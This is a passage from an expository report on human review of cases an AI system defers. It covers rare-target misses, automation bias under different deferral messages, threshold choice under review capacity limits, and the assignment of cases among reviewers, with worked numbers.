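Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the experiment by asking people to find a tool in pictures of everyday objects.

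People may miss rare targets because they get worse at distinguishing them from other objects, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists separate these with two measures:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets that people find, and F is the share of target-free images in which they wrongly report a target. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A higher criterion means that people need more evidence to say that a target is there. Applying the formulas to Fleck and Mitroff's average error rates gives:

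| Images with a target | Targets missed | False reports | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

People could distinguish tools from other objects equally well throughout, but they became more reluctant to report a tool. Larger reviews have found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average shift in the criterion (how willing people are to report a target), with no significant change in sensitivity (how well they can distinguish targets from other objects).

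Some of the misses were slips. When Fleck and Mitroff let another group correct their previous answer, the miss rates fell to 4%, 10% and 10%. Many people had apparently noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. Each group had only ten people, so the experiment can't show that the effect of rarity disappears completely, but a button that lets reviewers reverse their last decision is easy to add. The button will help less in a ten-minute review than in a search that takes a few seconds.

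Professionals miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. The later session took place in a laboratory, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, although radiologists would presumably try harder with scans they believe come from real patients.

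It is uncertain how much of this applies to a fall from 20% to 8%. The 8% is close to the middle row of the table, where people missed nearly twice as many targets as in the top row. But few of the experiments examined shares between 10% and 30%, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller effects when the two shares were closer together. They also found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which reviewers of deferred cases rarely do. The increase in misses for a review team would probably be smaller than in the laboratory.

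How common each type of error is matters, as well as the overall share of errors. In data from a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers who are good at catching common errors may still miss a rare one.

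A recent experiment suggests that mind wandering is part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained much of why people missed rare targets more often than common ones. The researchers don't conclude that it explains the whole difference, and the questions themselves may have brought people's attention back to the task. If they are right, breaks and more varied work could help reviewers where reminders to be careful would not.

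Slowing people down is less promising. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false reports. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a similar benefit by scattering known targets through the task, mainly for real targets that resembled the known ones. Seeded test cases might therefore keep reviewers alert as well as measure their accuracy. But raising the share of wrong decisions from 8% back to 20% with seeded cases would take about 12 an hour, or a third of the team's review capacity.

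### Removing repeats

If alerts lose their effect because too many don't matter, the obvious remedy is to stop sending the unimportant ones. Repeats are a good place to start because software can identify them easily. In a review queue, a repeat might be an application that someone submits twice, or another abstention each time the same patient has a new measurement. The system could attach the new case to the earlier one and show the reviewer only what has changed.

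The New York results support this, but only as a correlation. After clinicians had dismissed a reminder once, they still accepted about 12% of its repeats, perhaps because the first one had come at a bad moment. Removing every repeat would have lost those acceptances. A safer rule would let a case return if its information changes or a set time has passed.

Wong and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind for sepsis, in which each alert silenced further alerts about the same patient for eight hours. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those remaining were false. Silencing repeats may therefore relieve overload without giving staff much more reason to trust the next alert.

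A lower override rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers have become more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists originally overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. Removing 500 of the overridden alerts would leave 430 overrides out of 500 alerts, or 86%. The pharmacists would save time but accept the same 70 alerts as before.

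### Grouping cases with one cause

After a distribution shift, many cases may come from different patients or applicants but share an underlying problem, such as a new scanner. A reviewer can handle these cases together even though they aren't repeats. If the 46 harmless cases in the earlier example go into a separate group, the share needing correction in the main queue returns to 20%. Reviewers also have to work out what is unusual about the new scanner only once, rather than for every image.

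The evidence for grouping alerts is indirect, because none of these studies tested whether it leads to better decisions. The Australian doctors found simultaneous alerts hard to sort, and one wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

Grouping also carries a risk, because when nearly all the cases in a group are harmless, a reviewer working through the whole group could easily miss a rare wrong decision. Carefully examining a random sample may work better than looking quickly at every case, but finding no errors in the sample doesn't prove that the group has none. If 4 of the 46 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss all 4 about 9% of the time.

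### Ranking by consequence

Ranking cases by how much harm a mistake would do lets reviewers see the most serious ones first, when they are less likely to be tired. In a review of patient records cited by Ancker and colleagues, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides of drug warnings was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This suggests that showing minor alerts separately from serious ones could help.

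Hospitals already filter drug warnings to some extent. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that filtering by severity or clinical relevance was a common strategy, but only five of the 44 studies they included assessed clinical outcomes. Filtering may reduce the number of warnings without making patients safer.

A simple way to rank deferred cases is to multiply the probability that the provisional decision is wrong by the cost of the error. A decision with a 40% chance of being wrong and an error cost of €100 has an expected loss of €40. One with a 5% chance of being wrong and an error cost of €2,000 has an expected loss of €100, so it should be reviewed first. Ranking by the system's confidence alone would reverse that order. After a distribution shift, the probabilities may be unreliable, but the organisation usually still knows which mistakes would be the most expensive.

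## Automation bias and what reviewers are told about an abstention

Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time can get a case wrong by trusting the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The European Union's AI Act mentions it by name. Rosbach and colleagues, who tested pathologists working against a countdown, describe two kinds of error it produces. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person adopts a wrong output without checking it properly.

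In one meta-analysis, wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

An abstention might seem to rule out automation bias, since the system has declined to decide and has left the reviewer nothing to follow. But reviewers can still rely on the system too much in several ways:

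- The screen may still show the provisional decision, perhaps as a low-confidence suggestion.
- The system may withhold only some of its outputs for a case, and the remaining ones may draw attention away from the gaps.
- Reviewers may read the abstention as a sign, for example that the case is difficult or that the system found nothing wrong.
- Reviewers who have often seen the system get confident cases right may keep trusting it on the doubtful ones.

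### Habits from confident cases

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how people respond when a reliable system starts to make mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

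The comparison between right and wrong suggestions shows that even experts often follow a wrong suggestion from a system they have reason to trust, but it can't show how much of the fall was due to the ten correct suggestions at the start.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied the first failure after a run of correct advice and treated wrong advice and missing advice as separate problems. An abstention is missing advice that the system announces, so reviewers should at least notice it. Reviewers who see only deferred cases also have less chance to become too trusting, because a third of the provisional decisions they see in the running example are wrong. Overtrust is a bigger risk for someone who spends the morning spot-checking the system's own decisions, 97.5% of which are right, and the afternoon reviewing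 abstentions.

### Four messages about the same photographs

Bondi and colleagues tested what to show reviewers when the system abstains. They recruited 198 people online, taught them to look for animals in the Serengeti photographs, and gave them ten practice examples in which the model was right nine times. Each person then judged 80 photographs that the system had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions. The researchers chose these photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

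| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Only a notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both the notice and the prediction | about 59% |

The two approximate figures come from the paper's averages for pairs of conditions. The deferral notice alone worked best. Bondi and colleagues think it led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, and they suggest collecting response-time data to learn more.

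The prediction lowered accuracy most when it was wrong and appeared without the deferral notice. On the photographs the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on these photographs averaged 50.6% in the other conditions. Adding the notice therefore seems to have stopped wrong predictions from misleading people, although they still did better overall with the notice alone.

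Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. Bondi and colleagues' explanation for the larger drop is that the photographs the model got wrong tended to be hard for people too. Another possible explanation is that people find wrong predictions more persuasive.

When the model was right, people who hadn't seen its prediction were right about 66 times in 100. Seeing the prediction corrected about five of the other 34 judgements, or 15%. When the model was wrong, people who hadn't seen its prediction were right about 51 times in 100. Seeing it overturned about nine of those 51 correct judgements, or 17%. People changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases, but there were more correct answers for wrong predictions to overturn than wrong answers for right predictions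 to correct.

Seeing the model's prediction also increased people's agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when their confidence was low, compared with 4.5 points when it was high. This is relevant to deferred cases because reviewers will often be unsure about them.

Showing reviewers a correct prediction raises their accuracy by 5.1 points, and showing a wrong one lowers it by 8.7, so showing predictions helps on balance only if the model is right on more than 63% of deferred cases. In a normal hour of the running example, 67% of the provisional decisions are right, so showing them would raise accuracy by about half a point compared with no message. If a shift during a surge left only 57% right, showing them would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points. These effects are small, and the estimates assume that other reviewers would respond like the people who looked for animals in photographs.

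Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for every dataset, way of dividing the work or level of expertise. Two experts who work with the Serengeti images took the same survey, and the notice helped both, but the other effects differed somewhat. The notice also appeared on only half of the photographs, even though the system had deferred all of them. A team that reviews only abstentions would see the notice on every case and might soon stop paying attention to it.

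### When the system withholds part of its answer

A system can also abstain on only part of a case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to diagnose and treat patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. Some patients have more than one of these, and each needs its own treatment.

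The AI gave a separate score for each cause. Under selective prediction, it could withhold one score and show the others, with the words "the model defers to you" in its place. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see scores with selective prediction. They used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so that only about 11% of the withheld scores were correct. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a system that is very good at abstaining when its score would be wrong.

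For the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong, the results were:

| | No AI | Every score visible | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores clearly made decisions worse. Withholding them recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatments fell back to about their original level, but clinicians still missed 42 of every 100 needed treatments when the AI abstained, compared with 31 when they worked without it.

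When a patient had a condition that the model wrongly scored as unlikely, clinicians missed about as many treatments with the score hidden as with it visible. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the abstention as a "no", which would produce this result. They also suggest that seeing the scores made other causes come to mind more easily. Every clinician in the selective-prediction group had already had to confirm that an abstention did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. If they still misread it, explaining abstentions once at the start is not enough.

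The rise in missed treatments deserves some caution. The researchers chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, and abstention did better on that measure. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with every score visible and 62% with misleading scores withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not significant. Participants also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected comparisons with those cases.

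Prior experience with AI may affect how clinicians respond to an abstention. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than without AI. Among the 78 who had used one, it was 2 points higher. This analysis was exploratory, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance. The experienced group was older and had larger shares of men and physicians, any of which could explain the result. Longer medical training didn't seem to protect clinicians from this effect, since the rate rose by about 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 11 among physicians.

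### Why the lessons differ

In both experiments, seeing wrong predictions made people less accurate. When the system withheld those predictions, a deferral notice made people in the wildlife study more accurate than no message did, but clinicians who saw the notice did no better than without AI and missed more treatments.

One likely reason is that the clinicians could still see other outputs when the system abstained. The wildlife participants had only one question to answer per photograph, so an abstention left them with no other output to rely on. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and a blank for heart failure can easily conclude that pneumonia is the whole explanation. A border officer judging one scan is in much the same position as the wildlife participants, while an analyst whose system checks five aspects of a loan application and abstains on one is closer to the clinicians.

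The two studies also made different comparisons. The wildlife participants already knew about the AI when they judged photographs without a message, whereas the clinicians worked through their first three cases before hearing about it. Bondi and colleagues reported overall accuracy without separating missed animals from false sightings, so the notice could have changed the mix of errors in their study too.

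### Designing the deferral message

For a case with a single question, the wildlife results favour telling reviewers that the system abstained but hiding its provisional decision. Hiding the decision also prevents reviewers from simply approving it. The system can still record its decision and compare it with the reviewer's answer later. Because the two judgements are made separately, their agreement rate would be more informative than a count of approvals.

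When a case has several outputs, hiding all of them would be a mistake. Clinicians in the selective-prediction group made 83% of treatment decisions correctly on the conditions for which the AI was mostly right, compared with 76% without AI. It may be better to keep the reliable outputs and make the reviewer enter an answer for each withheld one, next to a reminder that a blank doesn't mean "no". Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a screen, but they recommend more training on what a deferral means. The message could also give the reason for the abstention, such as an unfamiliar type of scanner. Bondi and colleagues think more detailed information about uncertainty might help, but they tested only a plain notice.

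Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI advice did so less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A reviewer who can see a provisional decision may likewise accept it when they should ask for another document or consult a colleague.

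Seeing a system abstain on some cases can change how reviewers treat its advice on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that always gave advice, and the other had an AI that sometimes abstained. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while people less confident in their expertise tended to accept less.

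The abstentions were random and the advice was equally good in both groups, so better advice doesn't explain the difference. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to reduced mental effort, since self-described experts had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions. But the advice was always appropriate, so the experiment can't show whether these experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

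### Forecasting the accuracy of the whole system

Developers often forecast how accurate a system and its reviewers will be together with a formula like this:

joint accuracy = c × (1 − selective risk) + (1 − c) × h

Here c is coverage and h is the reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases. Evaluations based on stored labels take h from answers that people gave without the system. If their accuracy is different when they receive a deferred case, the forecast is wrong by

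(1 − c) × (h without the system − h on deferral)

The clinicians' results show roughly how large this error is. The AI withheld 28 of its 135 predictions, or 21%. If clinicians had treated those conditions as accurately as they did without AI, 79% of all treatment decisions in the selective-prediction group would have been correct. The actual figure was about 77%, still better than the 75% with every score visible or the 73% without AI. If the system had withheld half of its predictions with the same accuracy figures, the forecast would have been 72.5% and the result 69%. The error grows with the abstention rate, so it is largest in a surge.

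A standard correction wouldn't fix the forecast because the error can go in either direction. A forecast based on the wildlife participants' unassisted accuracy would have been too low when they saw the deferral notice and too high when they saw only the prediction. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the type of error, as it did with the clinicians' missed treatments.

The error can be much larger if h comes from ordinary cases instead of deferred ones. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used to tune their system, individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of images correctly. Participants in the experiment labelled only 58.4% of deferred images correctly when they were shown no message. The gap is too large to ignore, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the people were different and the researchers had balanced the sample.

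In the running example, suppose the reviewers are 90% accurate when they work alone but 83% accurate on deferred cases when they use the real screen. In normal conditions, they would make about five errors an hour, compared with a forecast of three. If the system deferred 76 cases an hour and they had time to review them all, they would make 13 errors an hour, compared with a forecast of about eight.

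The remedy is to measure accuracy on deferred cases, using the screen and message that reviewers will have at work. By the formula for seeded test cases in an earlier section, a team choosing between two messages would need about 3,060 judgements for each to detect a difference as small as that between 58.4% and 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues had 3,960 judgements. At six seeded cases a day, the example team would need nearly three years. Detecting an effect as large as the 8.7-point loss from wrong predictions takes only about 510 judgements per message, so a small team could test for serious problems and rely on published experiments for smaller differences.

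### Does a heavy workload increase reliance?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier studies and found that people become complacent, meaning they fail to monitor automation closely enough, when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. This finding applies less well to a reviewer working through a long queue than to one who also has to answer the phone, because the first can, at least in principle, give each case full attention in turn.

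Later work on time pressure is more relevant, but the results are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. Their own experiment found an increase. They modelled each pathologist's final estimate as a weighted combination of the AI's estimate and the one that the pathologist had made alone two weeks earlier:

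| | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

If the AI's estimate was ten percentage points higher, the final estimate was about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Pathologists who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence does not reliably show whether they have checked the output.

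Moving towards the AI's estimate usually didn't change a pathologist's conclusion. Pathologists followed the AI across the clinical cut-off in 67 of 560 assessments, and the change was an improvement in 29 of those.

Other recent papers offer less direct evidence. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, cites research in which people relied more on AI when the presentation of information demanded more mental effort. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, lists a study in which higher mental workload reduced clinicians' trust in AI. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a hurried reviewer may accept an output without trusting it if checking it would take too long.

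Workload can also make people ignore a system. The New York clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them, and the self-described experts in the finance experiment accepted less advice as the decisions went on, although the advice was always sound. Overloaded people may choose whatever response takes the least effort, which would explain all of these findings. The easiest response to a reminder is to dismiss it, while the easiest response to a provisional decision next to an "approve" button is to approve it. Hiding the provisional decision wouldn't remove the risk entirely, because a tired reviewer may still fall back on a default such as "no treatment needed".

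None of these studies tested that explanation, and neither deferral experiment varied the length of the queue. The wildlife participants each had a fixed set of 80 photographs. The clinicians typically spent about 20 minutes on nine cases and could stop and return later. The idea that a surge makes a badly designed message more harmful is therefore an inference from separate lines of evidence. Testing it would require an experiment that varied both the message and the number of waiting cases. Until then, a team that shows reviewers provisional decisions should plan for reviewers to follow them more often during a surge, when a larger share of those decisions may be wrong.

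## Choosing the threshold when review is costly and limited

The threshold table in the running example lists five operating points but doesn't show which to choose. The right choice depends on the cost of an error, the cost of a review, how often reviewers are wrong, and how many cases they can take. We can build a rule for choosing by adding these factors one at a time, starting by assuming that reviewers are always right and always available.

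### Chow's rule

Let q be the probability that the system's decision on a case would be wrong, C_err the cost of a wrong decision and C_rev the cost of a review. If the system decides, the expected loss is q × C_err. If it abstains, the loss is C_rev whatever the case. Chow's rule is to abstain when

q × C_err > C_rev, which is the same as q > C_rev / C_err

Suppose that a wrong decision costs €100 and ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs €15. The system should then abstain whenever it has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. Putting the 600 hourly cases in order, riskiest first, shows roughly where that cut falls:

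| Place in the hour's ranking | Share the system would get wrong | Loss avoided per review, perfect reviewer | Loss avoided per review, reviewer wrong on 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 12th | 42% | €42 | €38 |
| 13th to 30th | 28% | €28 | €24 |
| 31st to 60th | 17% | €17 | €13 |
| 61st to 120th | 7% | €7 | €3 |

With perfect reviewers, the system should defer about 60 cases an hour, at a threshold of 0.90. If an error cost only €60, the cut-off would be 25% and the system should defer only about 30 an hour.

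Chow's rule requires q to be a real probability, but many confidence scores only rank cases correctly. An organisation can convert scores into probabilities by checking how often past decisions with similar scores were wrong. That conversion may be out of date after a distribution shift.

The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) replace q × C_err with the expected loss of the best decision the system could make. The system abstains when that loss exceeds the cost of rejection. They add that the cost of rejection can be hard to state, for instance when errors and rejections have different physical units. It is hard, for example, to compare a missed tumour with ten minutes of a radiologist's time.

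### Adding the reviewer's own errors

Let e be the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong. Deferring now costs C_rev + e × C_err, so the system should defer when

(q − e) × C_err > C_rev

A reviewer error rate (e) of only 4% raises the cut-off from 15% to 19%. Reviewing the cases ranked 31st to 60th now avoids a loss of €13 per review, less than the €15 each review costs, so the system should defer about 30 cases instead of 60.

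If reviewers are equally accurate on every case, this only moves the threshold. If they aren't, no threshold on the system's confidence can select the cases where review avoids the most errors. For example, the system might get one case wrong 50% of the time and a reviewer 45% of the time, while their error rates on another case are 20% and 4%. A confidence threshold sends the first case to the reviewer before the second, although reviewing the second avoids three times as many errors. This problem with unpigmented melanomas led Madras and colleagues to learning to defer.

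### Adding a limit on reviews

So far, the system can buy as many reviews as it likes at €15 each. In practice the reviewers on duty are already paid for the hour, and the question is which cases should get the places they have. The best rule is to fill the places with the cases where the reviewer has the largest advantage, q − e. This amounts to deferring when

(q − e) × C_err > v

where v is just high enough to keep deferrals within the limit. Economists call v a shadow price. It is the loss that one more review would avoid, and it is zero if places are still free after every worthwhile case has one.

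Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version for any number of people and models. Each can take only a limited share of the cases and has a shadow price. The best policy gives each case to the person or model with the highest probability of being right minus that price. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses the same connection in reverse, handling a cap on abstentions by searching for the fixed abstention cost that leads to the same decisions.

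In the running example, a team that can review 30 cases an hour has a shadow price of about €13, which is the value of reviewing a 31st case. A review costs €15, so hiring isn't worthwhile. If absences cut the limit to 12 cases an hour, the shadow price rises to about €24, and an extra reviewer who handles six cases an hour would prevent €143 of losses each hour for €90 in wages.

Scores are often coarse, so many cases may fall exactly at the threshold. Franc and colleagues show that the best policy can then choose among them at random. If 20 cases are tied at the threshold and eight review places remain, each should have a 40% chance of review. Taking the first eight to arrive would leave people who apply late in the hour with no chance.

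### When each deferral makes the others worse

The shadow price is based on the assumption that reviewers stay equally accurate until the review slots run out, but the evidence on workload suggests that many would speed up and make more mistakes as their caseload grew. The reviewer may then get an additional deferred case wrong, and everyone has slightly less time for the rest.

The condition for this situation is a derivation made here, not a published result. Let n be the number of cases deferred per hour, riskiest first, and e(n) the reviewers' error rate at that load. Write S(n) for the errors left among the cases the system decides. Total errors per hour are

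S(n) + n × e(n)

Deferring one more case lowers the first term by q(n), the probability that the system would have got that case wrong. It raises the second by e(n), the chance that the reviewer gets the new case wrong, plus n × e′(n), where e′(n) is the rise in the reviewers' error rate for each further case per hour. The system should therefore defer one more case only while

q(n) > e(n) + n × e′(n)

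If reviews also cost money, C_rev / C_err goes on the right-hand side.

Suppose that reviewers in the running example get 4% of cases wrong at up to 30 cases an hour, and that each further case per hour raises their error rate by half a percentage point. At 30 deferrals an hour, they make 1.2 errors an hour. At 48, their error rate is 13% and they make 6.24. The system would get 20% of the 18 extra cases wrong, slightly more than the average for that part of the ranking because the riskiest cases are deferred first. Deferring them therefore prevents 3.6 system errors an hour but adds 5.04 reviewer errors, a net increase of 1.44.

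The best rate is 31 cases an hour, though it barely improves on 30. The 31st case has a 4.5% chance of being reviewed wrongly, and adding it raises the error rate on each of the other 30 by half a percentage point. Together these add 0.195 expected errors, just below the 0.20 expected if the system decided the case itself.

Now suppose a shift raises the system's error rate on the extra cases to 40%. The best rate becomes about 51 an hour. This table gives the change in total errors per hour compared with deferring 30:

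| Cases deferred per hour | Reviewers' error rate | Reviewer errors per hour | Change if the system errs on 20% of extra cases | Change if it errs on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 4.5% | 1.4 | about 0 | −0.2 |
| 36 | 7% | 2.5 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| 48 | 13% | 6.2 | +1.4 | −2.2 |
| 51 | 14.5% | 7.4 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| 62 | 20% | 12.4 | +4.8 | −1.6 |
| 36, with reviewers keeping their pace | 4% | 1.4 | −1.0 | −2.2 |

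A manager who compared average error rates would keep passing cases to the reviewers until the row for 62, because up to that point their average is below the system's 20%. By then, total errors have gone up by nearly five an hour.

In the last row, reviewers spend the full ten minutes on every case and stop at 36 an hour, leaving the system to decide the rest. They do much better than any hurried team when the system errs on 20% of the extra cases. When it errs on 40%, they match a hurried team's best result with 15 fewer reviews. A team can't work at exactly that rate for long without a growing queue, so a realistic limit would be a little lower and the gain a little smaller.

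These results depend heavily on the assumed slope of half a point per case. If the slope is a quarter of a point, the best rate when the system errs on 20% of the extra cases is 47 instead of 31. If the slope is a full point, the best rate is 30, and even one extra deferral does harm. An organisation would need to measure its reviewers at two or more loads to know which slope applies, and seeded test cases give such estimates slowly.

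The closest published work to this models fatigue over a working session. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that counts how many cases the reviewer has already handled and uses that count to decide whether to defer another. The reviewer's accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Two multipliers, which work like shadow prices, keep the total number of deferrals between a minimum and a maximum.

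Zhang and colleagues compared their system with four methods that assume constant human accuracy, using a standard set of photographs. Their system's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was higher than that of the best alternative by 0.8 percentage points when the reviewer barely tired, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5 points with rapid fatigue.

The reviewers were simulated, so these results show the value of allowing for fatigue if people tire as the model assumes. Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from a mammogram study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, and their system still performed better. But in the simulation every case is equally tiring, and the reviewer is no more likely to err on a hard image than on an easy one. The cases a system defers tend to be harder than average, so a real reviewer might tire sooner.

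### Deferral budgets

Many organisations set a deferral budget, a cap on the share of cases that may go to people, instead of working out the costs. Bondi and colleagues did this for the Serengeti photographs. They tried many pairs of cut-offs for the band of scores to defer, and kept the pair with the highest expected accuracy within the budget. On the data they used to choose the cut-offs, the models alone were right 97.2% of the time, and always choosing correctly between model and volunteer would have raised that to 99.4%. Accuracy was still improving at higher deferral rates, but they settled on 1% as an acceptable amount of human work.

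A developer can enforce a budget during or after training. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) adds a penalty to the training objective so that the system learns to meet a target coverage. A developer can instead set the threshold after training, as in the running example, which *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls coverage-calibration. Setting it afterwards is more practical for a team whose size changes, because nobody has to retrain the model when reviewers are ill.

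Some papers use "budget" for something else. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers that developers must buy to train a deferral system. That makes the system cheaper to build but doesn't limit how many cases it sends to people later.

The limits that Wu and colleagues study hold on average over the long run, so a 5% budget could send reviewers 20 cases an hour for twelve hours and 150 in the thirteenth. A review team therefore needs a limit for each hour or shift. Even then, a fixed threshold can overload reviewers at some times and leave avoidable errors at others, as Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*.

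### Dividing cases among several reviewers

Reviewers differ in what they are good at, so a system with limited review capacity can also choose who gets which case. Suppose two analysts can each review one case. Anna would be right on the first case with 95% probability and Ben with 94%. On the second case, Anna would be right with 90% probability and Ben with 60%. If the system assigns each case in turn to the best available analyst, Anna gets the first and Ben gets the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.84. The system can find the better assignment only if it considers both cases together.

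Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that does this. One model estimates how likely the automated decision is to be right, and another estimates the same for each analyst. For every batch of cases, a solver then looks for the assignment that maximises

the sum of P(correct | case i, decision-maker j) over all assigned pairs

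so that each case has one decision-maker and no analyst receives more than their limit for that batch. The limits enter only at this stage, so they can change from one shift to the next. The second model also needs just one analyst's past decision per case, which is usually all that an organisation has.

The test used a million artificial bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. A first model raised alerts, which were divided among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. Alves and colleagues varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of errors to create six scenarios, each with 25 variations. Their method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than the alternatives in five scenarios and no better than random assignment in the sixth.

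In one scenario with the larger number of alerts, the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1, was:

| How the system assigned the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| The classifier decides all of them | 4.01 |
| At random, within each limit | 3.5 |
| Best available analyst, one case at a time | 3.55 |
| Whole batch together | 3.19 |

Assigning each case to the best available analyst was no better than chance here. Choosing good analysts helps little if the system uses up their capacity on cases that others could have handled.

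The experiment doesn't help to decide how many cases to defer. To test the matching, Alves and colleagues gave about a tenth of the alerts to the classifier and a tenth to each analyst, whereas a real classifier can take any number. The analysts were simulated, and their accuracy did not depend on their caseload.

Assigning cases in batches also delays review. Wu and colleagues found that assigning bank-marketing cases in batches of 100 gave modest but consistent improvements over assigning them one by one. In the running example, 100 cases take ten minutes to arrive, so the first case in each batch would wait that long before anyone started on it. Very large batches did worse in their experiment because the system learned too slowly who was good at which cases.

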